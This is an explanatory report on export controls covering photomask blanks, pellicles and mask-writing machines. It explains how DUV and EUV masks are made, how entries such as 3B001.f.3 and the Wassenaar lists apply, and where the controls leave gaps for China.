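# Export controls on photomask blanks, pellicles and mask-making equipment

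## How masks are made and how export controls work

A photomask, also called a mask or reticle, is a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of a computer chip. A lithography machine sends light through the plate, or bounces light off it, to project a shrunken copy of the pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive film called resist. The machine then moves to the next spot on the wafer and repeats the exposure, so a single mask can print the same layer on many thousands of chips. An advanced processor needs dozens of masks.

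A chip factory, or fab, cannot print chips without masks, and several of the machines and materials used to make them have only two or three serious suppliers worldwide. The United States, Japan and several other governments require exporters to get a licence before shipping some of these goods to China. Many of the newer controls concern masks for extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the most advanced kind. Chinese fabs print their most advanced chips with the older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) kind, so the controls' effect on those chips depends largely on how they treat DUV masks.

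### From glass plate to fab

A mask begins as a polished plate of very pure quartz glass, six inches square and a quarter of an inch thick. A specialist company coats it with a thin film that blocks light, traditionally chromium, and then with resist. The coated plate is called a mask blank until it is patterned. Any pit or particle in the blank can cause a fault on every chip the mask prints, so much of a blank's value comes from its flatness and cleanliness.

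The mask maker then draws the pattern with a machine called a mask writer, which steers a beam of electrons or laser light across the resist, following the chip designer's file. Electron beams draw finer shapes, but lasers are faster and good enough for less demanding layers. A complex mask can take many hours to write because the beam builds up the pattern piece by piece.

*What is a Photomask?*, by the mask manufacturer Compugraphics, outlines the remaining steps in order. Developing the resist leaves a stencil, and etching transfers its pattern into the chrome. Staff measure the features' widths and positions on the plate, inspect the pattern for defects and repair those that matter. After a final clean, they attach a pellicle if the customer needs one. A pellicle is a thin transparent membrane on a frame that holds it a few millimetres above the pattern, so dust that lands on the membrane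 is too far out of focus to print.

Many DUV masks also shift the phase of the light. In an ordinary mask, some light spills from the clear areas into the dark ones and blurs the edge between them. A phase-shift mask has a layer that lets a little light through but puts it out of step with the light from the clear areas, so the two cancel at the edge and the printed line is sharper. *Product-Proven Binary Masks*, from the American mask maker Photronics, describes how the company makes one. Photronics patterns the top chrome layer with an electron beam or laser, then uses a plasma to etch the same pattern into a film of molybdenum, silicon, oxygen and nitrogen underneath. It recoats the plate with resist and exposes it a second time to define the active area, leaving chrome on the alignment marks and barcode. It then repairs the mask with a fine beam or the tip of an atomic-force microscope,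 and finally checks it with an instrument that reproduces the image the mask will cast on the wafer.

A phase-shift mask therefore goes through a writer twice, and the second pattern must line up with the first. This is probably why eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the American list of controlled goods, includes second-layer alignment error among its tests for mask writers.

Masks also need maintenance after delivery. Light and cleaning residues can cause haze on the surface, and pellicles tear or age. Photronics' *Our Services* describes a maintenance programme in which technicians remove the old pellicle, clean the mask, inspect it again and repair most damage. A fab that already has its masks still depends on a supply of pellicles and access to inspection tools.

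### DUV masks and EUV masks

DUV lithography uses light with a wavelength of 248 or 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Quartz is transparent at those wavelengths, so the light passes through the plate. The film on the plate stops or shifts the light that should not reach the wafer.

EUV light, at 13.5 nanometres, cannot pass through quartz or any other solid of useful thickness, so an EUV mask is a mirror. The blank maker deposits forty or more pairs of molybdenum and silicon layers, each pair about seven nanometres thick, on glass that barely expands when heated. Every boundary between layers reflects a little light, and the spacing keeps the reflections in step so that they add up. A patterned absorber on top creates the dark areas.

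This construction changes almost every stage of the work. A tiny bump beneath the stack distorts all the layers above it and disturbs the reflected light, and no repair tool can reach it. Mask makers try to find such flaws in the blank, preferably with EUV light because other light may miss them, and then shift the pattern so that the absorber covers them. The pellicle is also harder to make. Light crosses it on the way in and again on the way out, so the membrane must be extremely thin yet survive intense heating.

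EUV masks thus need their own blanks, coating machines, inspection tools and pellicles. Those goods are easy to regulate because they have hardly any other use, so a control list can simply name them, as the American list in the eCFR does with EUV pellicles. DUV goods are harder to regulate because the same kind of quartz blank may end up as a mask for a car's engine controller or for an AI processor. The American list does include some DUV items, such as certain phase-shift masks, but it has to define them by their performance or by the chip they print.

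### Why DUV needs more masks per layer

Optics limits how fine a pattern one exposure can print. The usual formula is

smallest half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

where the half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and k stands for the difficulty of the process. For a single exposure k cannot fall below 0.25, the value that the American list also uses for rating lithography machines. The best DUV machines combine 193-nanometre light with a numerical aperture of 1.35, which gives about 36 nanometres. Lines can then repeat no more often than every 72 nanometres, and in practice fabs stay somewhat above that. A standard EUV machine, with an aperture of 0.33, has a theoretical limit near 10 nanometres.

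A fab with only DUV machines gets past the limit by splitting one layer between several masks, a practice called multiple patterning. Suppose a layer needs lines 20 nanometres wide, one every 40 nanometres. The first mask prints every other line, at a spacing of 80 nanometres that the machine can handle, and a second mask prints the lines in between. If the second set lands 3 nanometres to one side, the gaps between lines alternate between 17 and 23 nanometres instead of the intended 20. With a single mask, the mask writer would set those gaps when it drew the pattern, but with two masks they also depend on how the errors in each mask combine and how accurately the lithography machine aligns them.

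Another method avoids part of this problem. The fab prints one coarse pattern, grows a thin film on the sides of each line, and strips away the pattern, leaving two finer lines of film in place of each original line. But the result is a plain grating, and the fab needs further masks to cut it into circuits, so this method also raises the mask count.

The pattern on a mask is four times the size of the pattern printed on the wafer, which gives mask makers some relief, but the tolerances are still tight. In an example from the encyclopedia article *Photomask*, a 25-nanometre feature on the wafer is 100 nanometres wide on the mask, so a 5 per cent tolerance is 1.25 nanometres on the wafer and 5 nanometres on the mask.

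Multiple patterning takes longer and lowers yield, but it works. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, produced its first generation of 7-nanometre chips in 2018 without EUV. Denying a country EUV machines therefore does not stop it from making advanced chips, but it does make that country's fabs more dependent on good mask writers and good DUV masks than they would be with EUV.

### Who supplies what

The table lists leading suppliers by headquarters country. It does not rank them by market share, and it leaves out Chinese firms.

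| Item | Leading suppliers | Main export law |
|---|---|---|
| Electron-beam mask writers | NuFlare, JEOL | Japan |
| | IMS Nanofabrication | Austria and EU |
| Laser mask writers | Mycronic | Sweden and EU |
| | Heidelberg Instruments | Germany and EU |
| DUV mask blanks | Hoya, Shin-Etsu Chemical | Japan |
| | S&S Tech | South Korea |
| EUV mask blanks | Hoya, AGC | Japan |
| Coating tools for EUV blanks | Veeco | United States |
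| Pellicles | Mitsui Chemicals, Shin-Etsu Chemical | Japan |
| | FST | South Korea |
| Finished masks, sold to outside customers | Tekscend (formerly Toppan Photomask), Dai Nippon Printing | Japan |
| | Photronics | United States |
| Mask inspection | Lasertec | Japan |
| | KLA | United States |
| Mask repair | Carl Zeiss | Germany and EU |
| | Bruker | United States |

Japan appears in most rows and has few rivals in blanks. An American control that Japan does not match would leave much of this trade unaffected unless American law also covered the Japanese goods. It sometimes does when a foreign factory relies on American technology.

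Which country's export law applies depends mainly on where a shipment leaves from, so a company's headquarters is only a first guide. Hoya, for example, makes EUV blanks in Singapore as well as Japan. The largest chipmakers, including TSMC, Samsung and Intel, also make many of their own masks, which may never cross a border.

### Lists, uses and users

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of most of these goods from the United States. BIS (2023) justified its rule on chipmaking equipment by citing China's military modernisation and human rights abuses, and argued that AI built on advanced chips would speed up military decisions, planning and logistics. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (BIS, 2024) repeated those grounds and added that China's drive for a self-sufficient chip industry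 was itself part of the threat.

Governments have three main ways to decide which exports need a licence. A list control depends on what the item is. If its specifications match an entry on the list, the exporter needs a licence for the destinations that entry covers. An end-use control depends on what the item is for. The most important American example for masks is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, which extends the licence requirement beyond the list when the exporter knows that the goods are going to one of the uses it describes. An end-user control depends on the buyer. The main American one is the Entity List, a register of companies and institutions that the government considers a risk. The Bureau of Industry and Security keeps the end-use and end-user rules in a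 separate part of its regulations, and one sale can fall under all three kinds of control. Other countries, including Japan, have "catch-all" rules that serve a similar purpose for unlisted goods.

Each entry on the American list has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart* explains how to read one. In 3B001.f.3, the entry for mask writers, the parts mean the following:

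- 3 is the category, electronics.
- B is the group, which covers test, inspection and production equipment.
- 001 falls in the range 000 to 099, which the Bureau reserves for items it controls for national security. The last digit is a serial number.
- f is the paragraph for lithography goods, and f.3 is the item within it, equipment specially designed for making masks.

An exporter who has found the right number looks up the reasons for control in the entry and checks them against a chart of countries. A mark where the reason and the country meet means the sale needs a licence, unless one of several standing exceptions applies. The Bureau gives the example of an imaginary item bound for Chad and controlled for both national security and anti-terrorism reasons. Chad has a mark in the relevant national security column but none under anti-terrorism, so only the national security control creates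 a licence requirement. If neither column had a mark, the exporter would still have to check the end-use and end-user rules.

Similar entries on the control list can apply to different countries. Under the eCFR list, the controls on mask writers and EUV blanks follow the national security column of the chart, which exempts most American allies. EUV pellicles and EUV inspection tools need a licence only for Macau and a group of countries under American arms embargoes, including China. Certain finished EUV masks need a licence worldwide, with an exception meant for countries that have adopted equivalent controls.

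The Bureau controls some items solely for anti-terrorism reasons. These "AT-only" items carry numbers such as 3B991 and 3B992 and include many ordinary masks, coated mask plates, inspection tools and simpler mask-making machines. China has no mark in the anti-terrorism column, so AT-only items can go there without a licence unless an end-use or end-user control applies. The inclusion of mask blanks on the American list therefore does not necessarily mean that their sale to China is restricted.

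### A licence requirement is not a ban

When a sale does need a licence, the outcome depends on how officials review the application, so a control list alone cannot show how much trade has stopped. Officials may presume denial or judge each case on its facts. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200, an AI chip, and its equivalents from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau. Exporters still needed a licence, but their chance of getting one had improved. The bureau also uses case-by-case review for some applications to export the chip equipment it controls specifically towards China and other embargoed countries.

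### What counts as an advanced chip

The American end-use rules turn on the term "advanced-node integrated circuit". In Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms*, as it stood in August 2026, a chip qualifies if it meets any of these tests:

| Type of chip | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Logic (processors) | A non-planar transistor design, or a production node of 16/14 nanometres or less |
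| NAND flash (storage) | 128 or more layers of memory cells |
| DRAM (working memory) | A cell area below 0.0026 square micrometres, or more than 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die |

Non-planar transistors rise above the silicon surface so that the gate can wrap around several sides of the channel. The DRAM cell limit corresponds to a square about 51 nanometres on a side. Chipmakers use through-silicon vias, which are vertical wires through the chip, to stack memory dies for AI processors.

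DUV machines with multiple patterning can make logic chips well below the 16/14-nanometre threshold, so under the definition the end-use rules can cover some DUV masks and materials that the list does not restrict. An American supplier of DUV blanks may not need a licence to sell to a Chinese fab that makes only older chips, but may need one to sell the same blank to a fab that it knows makes advanced-node chips.

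## The Wassenaar list and the countries that went beyond it

Much of the American control list is copied from an international list kept by the Wassenaar Arrangement. The arrangement dates from 1996 and keeps one list of weapons and another of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists 42 members, including the United States, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Germany and Russia. China, Taiwan and Singapore are not members.

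The members' technical experts review the lists each year, and a plenary meeting, usually in Vienna in December, adopts the changes. The members decide by consensus, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by NTI, an American non-profit that works on weapons threats. Any member can therefore block a new entry.

A change agreed at Wassenaar has no legal force in a member country until that country writes it into its own law, which can take most of a year. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) cites the Wassenaar list of 5 December 2024 as a source, and those amendments took effect in the European Union only in November 2025.

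Members also decide for themselves which exports to license. Under COCOM, the Western body that controlled trade with the Soviet bloc during the Cold War, one government could veto another's export. Wassenaar has no such veto, so Dutch officials may approve a sale that American officials would refuse. Members commit to controlling the items on the list, but they can still approve exports of those items to China.

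### Which mask entries are Wassenaar entries

The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025), which sets out the law as of 16 December 2025, prints a code under each entry that comes from an international regime. The code for Wassenaar is W. Entry 3B001, on chipmaking equipment, has a W, and its mask paragraphs cover:

- f.3: mask writers that meet certain limits on precision
- g: masks designed for the chips in entry 3A001
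- h: other phase-shift masks, if they are for lithography machines with a wavelength below 245 nanometres
- i: templates for imprint lithography, which stamps a pattern instead of projecting it
- j: blanks for EUV masks

Another W entry, 3D003, covers software for working out the patterns on EUV masks. Entry 3B501, which has no code, covers EUV pellicles and the EUV masks that paragraph g does not include. The United Kingdom controls these items without a Wassenaar decision.

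The shared entries cover more DUV masks than the newer entries do. Paragraph h covers phase-shift masks for 193-nanometre machines, but not those for 248-nanometre machines or for unlisted memory chips. Paragraph g depends on 3A001, but the British list puts fast AI processors in a separate entry, 3A501, so a DUV mask for a processor that only 3A501 describes falls outside paragraph g. If that mask also has no phase-shift layer, no mask entry on the list covers it.

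In the table below, "yes" means the country applies the Wassenaar entry. A year shows when a country or the EU first listed an item that is not on the Wassenaar list. EU entries apply directly in the Netherlands, so the Dutch column differs only where the Dutch government acted earlier. The British column follows the December 2025 list. A question mark means coverage is uncertain.

| Item | Wassenaar | US | Japan | EU | UK | Netherlands |
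|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise mask writers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Masks for chips in 3A001 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Phase-shift masks, below 245 nm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EUV blanks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other EUV masks | No | 2024 | ? | 2025 | By 2025 | 2025 |
| EUV pellicles | No | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 | By 2025 | 2023 |
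| EUV mask inspection tools | No | 2023 | 2023 | 2026 | Not in 2025 | 2026 |
| Coating machines for EUV blanks | No | 2023 | 2023 | ? | Not in 2025 | ? |
| DUV blanks, pellicles and mask inspection tools | No | AT-only or unlisted | No | No | No | No |

Britain may already have closed the gaps in its controls. In October 2026 the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade announced updates to the controls on chipmaking equipment in *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026), as part of the country's "wider international commitments". Ministers laid the regulations before Parliament on 3 November and planned for them to take effect on 1 December, according to the updated text in Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026).

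### How the mask entries changed

The American AT-only entries keep much older limits. Entry 3B991 covers laser and ion-beam mask-making machines that can draw lines finer than 2.5 micrometres, and it exempts some simple masks with features of that size or larger. Leading chipmakers moved below that size around 1980, so the figure probably comes from Cold War controls.

Wassenaar's early lists were already more selective. They controlled mask writers with a beam spot smaller than 0.2 micrometres. The current entry lowers the limit to 65 nanometres and adds a test of placement accuracy. The lower limit releases every machine with a spot size between the two. Members have periodically released equipment in this way as it became common. Where the United States still wanted some control over such goods, it could keep them in an AT-only entry.

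The British text now marks one of its three tests for mask writers as "Not used", along with paragraphs c and d of 3B001, which once covered etching and deposition machines. Controls on these machines have since returned in 3B501, with new technical limits and no W.

Wassenaar members added EUV blanks to the list in the late 2010s, as chipmakers prepared to use EUV in production. In December 2019, the members agreed to add the software for EUV mask patterns. They appear to have added no mask items to the shared list since then.

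### The blockage and the way around it

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made agreement on new chip controls much harder. The European Commission (2025) wrote in the recitals to its 2025 list that the international regimes had made few changes in 2024 because Russia's behaviour had made it difficult for them to reach decisions.

Wassenaar still functions, however. Its plenary of 3 and 4 December 2025 updated entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, and removed certain temperature sensors. The chair's statement mentions no change to chip or mask controls. The Arrangement published the new list on 5 December, as the Chaudfontaine Newsletter (2025) records, and scheduled its next plenary for December 2026. Members can evidently still agree on many technical matters, so the blockage seems selective.

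Governments that wanted chip controls began to put matching items on their national lists instead. Safekipedia's online encyclopedia article *Wassenaar Arrangement* calls this "Wassenaar minus one". In July 2023, Japan added items including EUV pellicles and inspection tools for EUV masks. From September 2023, the Netherlands listed EUV pellicles and the machines that make them, and the United States published its own additions in October.

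In September 2024 the United States gave other countries a reason to copy its controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) required a licence to send certain chip, quantum and 3D-printing items anywhere in the world, but exempted shipments to countries whose own lists contain equivalent controls. The exception is called Implemented Export Controls, and the Bureau keeps a table of which countries qualify for which items.

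The only mask item in the 2024 rule is 3B001.q, the American counterpart of the British entry for other EUV masks. The Bureau reviews licence applications for China with a presumption of denial, those for a group made up of most Wassenaar members with a presumption of approval, and the rest case by case. A close partner that is slow to copy the control therefore faces mainly extra paperwork. The Bureau acknowledged that the relevant regime had not yet adopted the items, so it controlled them for regional stability as well as national security. American law still requires the Bureau to seek their addition to the multilateral list.

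The EU first had to solve a legal problem. Its dual-use regulation lets the Commission amend the common list to match commitments that member states have accepted as members of the international regimes, but Wassenaar as a whole had adopted nothing. According to the same recitals, the member states informed the Commission on 23 May 2025 that they had all accepted further controls, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". That phrase appears to have met the legal test, which depends on what the member states have accepted and does not require Russia's agreement.

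The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) followed on 8 September. The European Studies Unit's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* (2025) explains that the regulation dealt partly with risks on which EU members agreed but the regimes could not agree unanimously. The regulation took effect on 15 November, after a two-month period in which the European Parliament and the Council could object. Mondaq's *European Commission revises dual use list* names EUV masks and EUV pellicles among the additions.

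A year later, in its September 2026 update, the EU added equipment for developing and inspecting EUV masks to its control list, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). Bollhalder (2026), in *EU-Dual-Use-Kontrollliste*, notes that the EU again included its own controls in addition to those from the regimes. The new list took effect on 20 November 2026, according to *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from the trade software company AEB.

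### Whether parallel lists are as good as a common one

When only a few countries make an item, matching national lists can achieve most of what a common list would. American and Japanese companies lead the market for mask inspection tools, so it matters little whether Argentina or Malta controls them. Parallel lists also avoid Russia's veto over the Wassenaar list, and they sacrifice no coordination on licensing, because Wassenaar members have always made those decisions separately.

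They are slower to cover every supplier, though. The EU listed inspection tools for EUV masks three years after Japan and the United States did. Until then, its list had no entry written for the instruments that Germany's Carl Zeiss makes for examining EUV masks. The delay probably did little harm, since Chinese fabs had no commercial EUV machines that could use such masks. A three-year gap would matter far more for a DUV item.

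EU countries can fill such gaps individually, but the procedure is cumbersome. A member state may adopt a national control list, and each of the other governments then decides whether to require licences for exports of the items on it. The Commission publishes a compilation of national lists for this purpose, which includes Dutch controls on lithography, deposition, etching and metrology equipment (Global Sanctions, *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*, 2026).

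Rules for unlisted goods vary even within one country. The Official Journal of the European Union (2026) cites separate decrees for the Belgian regions of Flanders and Wallonia. Both require a licence when an exporter has grounds to suspect one of the dangerous uses described in EU law. The general EU rule applies only when the exporter knows of such a use or the authorities have warned of it.

Countries outside the group that coordinates the new controls are a larger weakness. South Korea has a pellicle maker, FST, and a blank maker, S&S Tech. A new Wassenaar entry would commit the South Korean government to controlling the item, whereas it can choose whether to follow an American or Dutch entry. Taiwan and Singapore model their lists on the EU's, so European additions apply there too, but only once each government adopts the update. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would put more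 pressure on allies to align their controls.

Parallel national lists of EUV mask items come close to a common list because there are few suppliers and most of their governments have imposed controls. But those governments have done almost nothing about DUV masks, and Russia's veto cannot explain that, since national lists do not need Russia's consent.

The same governments did extend their controls on DUV lithography machines. The Wassenaar list controls machines that reach 45 nanometres or less under the usual half-pitch formula, with k set at 0.35. The best DUV machines come out at 193 × 0.35 ÷ 1.35, or about 50 nanometres, so the list doesn't cover them. The newer British entry in 3B501 sets k at 0.25, which brings them under the limit, and controls those that can also align one layer with another to within 1.5 nanometres. The governments could have written a similar performance test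 for the blanks and inspection tools used for DUV masks, but the mask items they added were all for EUV.

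## Machines that write masks

Mask writers are an exception to this neglect of DUV. Their entry, 3B001.f.3, covers machines based on how finely and accurately they can draw, without mentioning EUV or DUV, so it applies equally to writers that make masks for either.

### How the machines draw

Early electron-beam writers swept one round spot across the plate, line by line. A finer spot gave a finer pattern but took much longer, because halving its width quadruples the number of spots needed to fill the plate. Around 2000 most mask makers moved to variable-shaped-beam writers. These send the beam through a square opening and steer it onto a second opening, so that only the overlap gets through. The machine can change the overlap to expose rectangles of different sizes, each in a single shot.

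Writing time then depends on the number of shots. A straight line needs only a few, but a curve needs many because it is built from tiny rectangles. This became a problem when chipmakers began to use software that works backwards from the image they want on the wafer, because the mask patterns it produces are full of curves.

Multi-beam writers solve the problem by drawing with hundreds of thousands of spots at once. A plate of tiny holes splits one broad electron beam into many, and a chip beneath it has a pair of electrodes for each beam. A voltage across a pair turns its beam off by bending it into a barrier. Lenses shrink the array by a factor of 200 while a moving stage carries the mask underneath. The array passes over every point on the mask whatever the pattern, so a curve takes no longer to write than a straight line. IMS's *Our products* describes the MBMW-101, which the Austrian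 company has supplied since 2016. It has 262,144 beams in a field 82 micrometres wide and writes a mask in less than ten hours.

Shaped-beam writers are still useful for advanced chips. NuFlare designed one, the EBM-9500, for masks of the 7-nanometre generation, expecting fabs to print most layers with DUV and multiple patterning.

Laser writers sweep focused spots of light across the resist. They make masks more cheaply than electron beams do and write 70 to 75 per cent of the more than 600,000 chip masks made each year, according to Mycronic's *The new SLX series*. The most precise model in that series, the SLX 3, draws lines as narrow as 400 nanometres on the mask and makes masks for chips down to about the 90-nanometre node. It can write a mask in one hour with a single pass. Three overlapping passes take three hours but average out some errors, which reduces the misalignment of a second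 pattern from 60 to 30 nanometres.

Mask makers prefer to use lasers to write all but the most critical masks for an advanced chip, according to Applied Materials' *October 2018 Edition* (2018). They also use lasers to add the second pattern to phase-shift masks.

### Why three measurements matter

The size of the spot limits how small a shape the writer can draw and how sharp its corners can be. Printing shrinks the pattern fourfold, so a 65-nanometre spot on the mask corresponds to about 16 nanometres on the wafer.

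Image placement error is the distance between a feature's actual position on the mask and its intended one. An error of 17 nanometres on the mask becomes 4.25 on the wafer. If a fab splits a layer between two such masks and their errors are independent, the combined error is √(4.25² + 4.25²), or about 6 nanometres, before the lithography machine adds its own. An error this large would ruin a layer with 20-nanometre gaps between its lines. By 2009 the industry's technology roadmap required placement errors of no more than 3.8 nanometres on masks for chips with a 32-nanometre half-pitch, and no more than 2.7 if the fab used double patterning.

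Second-layer overlay, the alignment of a second pattern with the first, matters for phase-shift masks because a large error misplaces the edge of the chrome relative to the phase-shifting film.

### The test in 3B001.f.3

The eCFR list covers equipment specially designed for mask making that uses a deflected, focused beam of electrons, ions or laser light and meets at least one of two tests:

- **Spot and placement:** the spot is smaller than 65 nanometres and the image placement error is less than 17 nanometres.
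- **Overlay:** the second-layer overlay error is less than 23 nanometres.

The spot size is the "full width at half maximum", the distance across the spot between the points where its intensity is half the peak. Both error limits use "mean + 3 sigma", the average error plus three times the standard deviation, which measures how widely the errors scatter around that average.

Suppose an engineer measures the overlay error at eight points on a mask and finds 4, 8, 8, 8, 10, 10, 14 and 18 nanometres, all in the same direction. (A real test would use many more points and both directions.) The errors add up to 80, so the mean is 10. The squared differences from the mean add up to 128. Dividing by eight gives 16, and the square root gives a sigma of 4. The result is

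10 + (3 × 4) = 22 nanometres

which is below 23, so f.3 covers the machine. If every error were 2 nanometres larger, the scatter would be the same but the result would be 24, and the machine would fail the overlay test.

Manufacturers often publish only the "3 sigma" part, which would be 12 nanometres in both cases, so a machine can look more accurate in a brochure than it is under the legal test.

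### Four machines compared with the limits

| Machine | Spot | Placement error | Second-layer overlay | Likely classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NuFlare MBM-4000, multi-beam | 12 nm in the previous model | 1.1 nm (3 sigma) | – | f.3 |
| JEOL JBX-3050MV, shaped beam | Varies by shot | 10 nm | – | f.3 |
| Mycronic SLX 3, laser | Above 130 nm (estimate) | 20 nm (3 sigma) | 30 nm (mean + 3 sigma) | AT-only |
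| Applied Materials Alta 4700, laser | Above 125 nm (estimate) | – | 20 nm (largest error) | Possibly f.3 |

The MBM-4000 is the easiest machine to classify. NuFlare began selling it in 2025 for masks of the 1.4-nanometre generation, and it has 500,000 beams, according to NuFlare Technology's *Received Excellence Award at 'Semiconductor of the Year 2026' in the Semiconductor* (2026). Kojima, Saito and Nakayamada (2024) give a beam size of 12 nanometres for its predecessor, the MBM-3000. Unless the new beam is several times wider, the MBM-4000 would fall outside the spot-and-placement test only if its average placement error reached almost 16 nanometres.

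The MBMW-101 also seems to pass easily. IMS gives its resolution as 14 nanometres and its "positional accuracy" as 0.1 nanometres. The 0.1 figure is probably the step by which the machine can shift an edge, since errors on finished masks are much larger.

JEOL's *JBX-3050MV Electron Beam Lithography System* describes an older machine for masks of the 45 to 32-nanometre generations, with a position accuracy of 10 nanometres or better. The entry doesn't say how to measure the spot of a beam that changes shape, but the overlay test probably determines whether the machine is controlled. If 10 nanometres is a 3-sigma figure and the errors in the two patterns are independent, their combined scatter is about 14 nanometres. The average misalignment would then have to reach 9 nanometres for the machine to fail the overlay test.

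The SLX 3 fails both tests. In air, a lens cannot focus light to a spot much narrower than half its wavelength. The SLX 3 uses 266-nanometre light, so its spot is at least twice as wide as the spot-size test allows. Its best overlay, 30 nanometres, is also too large. It therefore falls under 3B991.b.2.d.2, the AT-only paragraph for ion-beam and laser mask writers.

All current laser writers use wavelengths too long for the spot-and-placement test, so f.3 can cover them only through the overlay test. The Alta 4700 may meet that test. Its developers reported a largest second-layer error of 20 nanometres, which is close to the legal limit, but the limit applies to the mean plus 3 sigma. Applied Materials' *Products & Technologies* presents the current version, the 4700DP, mainly as a machine for mature chips but says it also supports masks for leading-edge ones.

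An electron-beam writer that fails both tests usually falls under 3B991.b.1.j. That AT-only paragraph requires only one of five features, such as electrostatic deflection, a shaped beam, or position feedback precise to 1 micrometre, and almost any electron-beam mask writer has at least one. Paragraph b.2.d.1 covers cameras that build up a mask by projecting the same image repeatedly. These cameras cannot meet f.3, however accurate they are, because they have no deflected, focused beam.

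The requirement for a deflected, focused beam may leave some laser machines uncontrolled. Mycronic's earlier Sigma writers projected a small image from an array of tiny mirrors. A modern machine of that type might beat the overlay limit, but its maker could argue that it does not use such a beam.

### Machines that write directly on wafers

Some electron-beam machines can draw a circuit on a wafer without a mask. They are too slow for mass production, but laboratories use them for research and small batches. Paragraph f.4 covers these machines if their beam is no wider than 15 nanometres or their overlay error is below 27 nanometres (mean + 3 sigma).

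A machine that writes patterns directly on wafers can often write masks too. JEOL's *JBX-A9 Series Electron Beam Lithography System* describes a model that accepts both 300-millimetre wafers and 9-inch masks. Its overlay accuracy is 9 nanometres and it can draw lines 8 nanometres wide, which puts it within f.4. In 2016 JEOL tested another of its direct writers, a JBX-6300FS, for both jobs (JEOL, *Site Acceptance Test Results*, 2016).

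For machines as precise as the JBX-A9, the choice between f.3 and f.4 makes little difference, since both require a licence for China. It matters more for less precise machines. For example, an electron-beam system with a 20-nanometre beam, a placement error of 15 nanometres and an overlay error of 30 nanometres falls under f.3 if its maker specially designed it for mask making. If the maker designed it only for wafers, it falls outside f.4 and is subject only to anti-terrorism (AT) controls, although a buyer might still use it to write masks.

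This loophole has limited value because the machines are slow. The pattern area of a full-size mask is about 104 by 132 millimetres. Even at the JBX-A9's maximum of 200 million steps a second, covering that area with 8-nanometre spots would take about twelve days. Spots twice as wide would cut that to three days. A laboratory could make a few masks this way, but a commercial mask shop could not fill its orders. Laser machines that draw on wafers fall outside f.4, but the AT-only paragraph b.2.h covers those that can draw patterns finer than 2.5 micrometres.

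### Used machines, parts and service

Entry 3B001 covers used equipment as well as new, so a fifteen-year-old shaped-beam writer that still meets the limits needs a licence. American law also applies when an owner in another country resells an American-made writer to China. But many used laser writers may be controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, and a large number could soon reach the market. Mycronic estimated in 2022 that most laser writers then in use were 15 to 25 years old and approaching replacement.

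Controls on parts give exporting governments some influence over machines they have already allowed into China. The heading of 3B001 also covers specially designed components and accessories, and a multi-beam writer will eventually stop working unless such components are replaced regularly. NuFlare has reported that its electron source lasts about a year and the chip that switches the beams somewhat longer. IMS's equivalent chips last more than two and a half years on average.

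The control does not cover every spare part. The American definition of "specially designed" excludes a component if an equivalent one is used in a production machine that is controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons. A beam-switching chip probably has no such equivalent, but a pump or power supply may well have one. The exception for shipments worth up to $500 does not help Chinese buyers, because China is not among the eligible countries.

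An upgrade can change a machine's classification if it improves the spot, placement or overlay enough. Neither test measures speed, so an upgrade that only makes a machine write faster does not move it closer to the limits in f.3. In 2018, for example, Applied Materials introduced a new software-based data system to make the Alta 4700 write faster.

Software for a listed machine may need its own licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security clarified in its December 2024 rule that a software key that unlocks hardware falls under the software entry corresponding to that hardware. A manufacturer therefore cannot ship a listed writer with some functions locked and treat the key as an ordinary file.

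Repair visits are harder to control through a list. The engineer's replacement parts and software may need licences, but the related technology entry, 3E001, covers know-how for developing or producing equipment and excludes most instructions for running and repairing it. The United States separately restricts what Americans may do to support advanced chip production in China. When a Japanese engineer services a Japanese mask writer, mainly Japanese law applies.

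### Sales to China

Announcements by makers of mask writers can be too vague to show which sales go to China. In December 2024, Mycronic (2024) announced an order worth $6 million to $8 million for an SLX writer, with delivery planned for early 2026, and identified the buyer only as an existing customer in Asia. By then it had received more than 60 orders for the series. The company has an office in Shanghai, but that does not show how many of the machines went to Chinese customers.

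Licensing records would not fill this gap. Sweden applies the same Wassenaar thresholds as the United States, so an SLX 3 that performs as the brochure describes needs no licence under the mask-writer entry. An exporter would have to apply only if another rule covered the buyer or the use. A multi-beam writer would need a licence from Japan if NuFlare made it or from Austria if IMS did, and American rules on foreign-made goods may also apply.

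### Whether one wide threshold is a good idea

The MBM-4000's published placement error is about fifteen times smaller than the limit in f.3. The loose limit is still useful for DUV because it covers shaped-beam writers, including those that NuFlare designed for 7-nanometre masks. A limit that only multi-beam machines could meet would release these writers from control, though they are good enough for the multiple patterning that Chinese fabs use.

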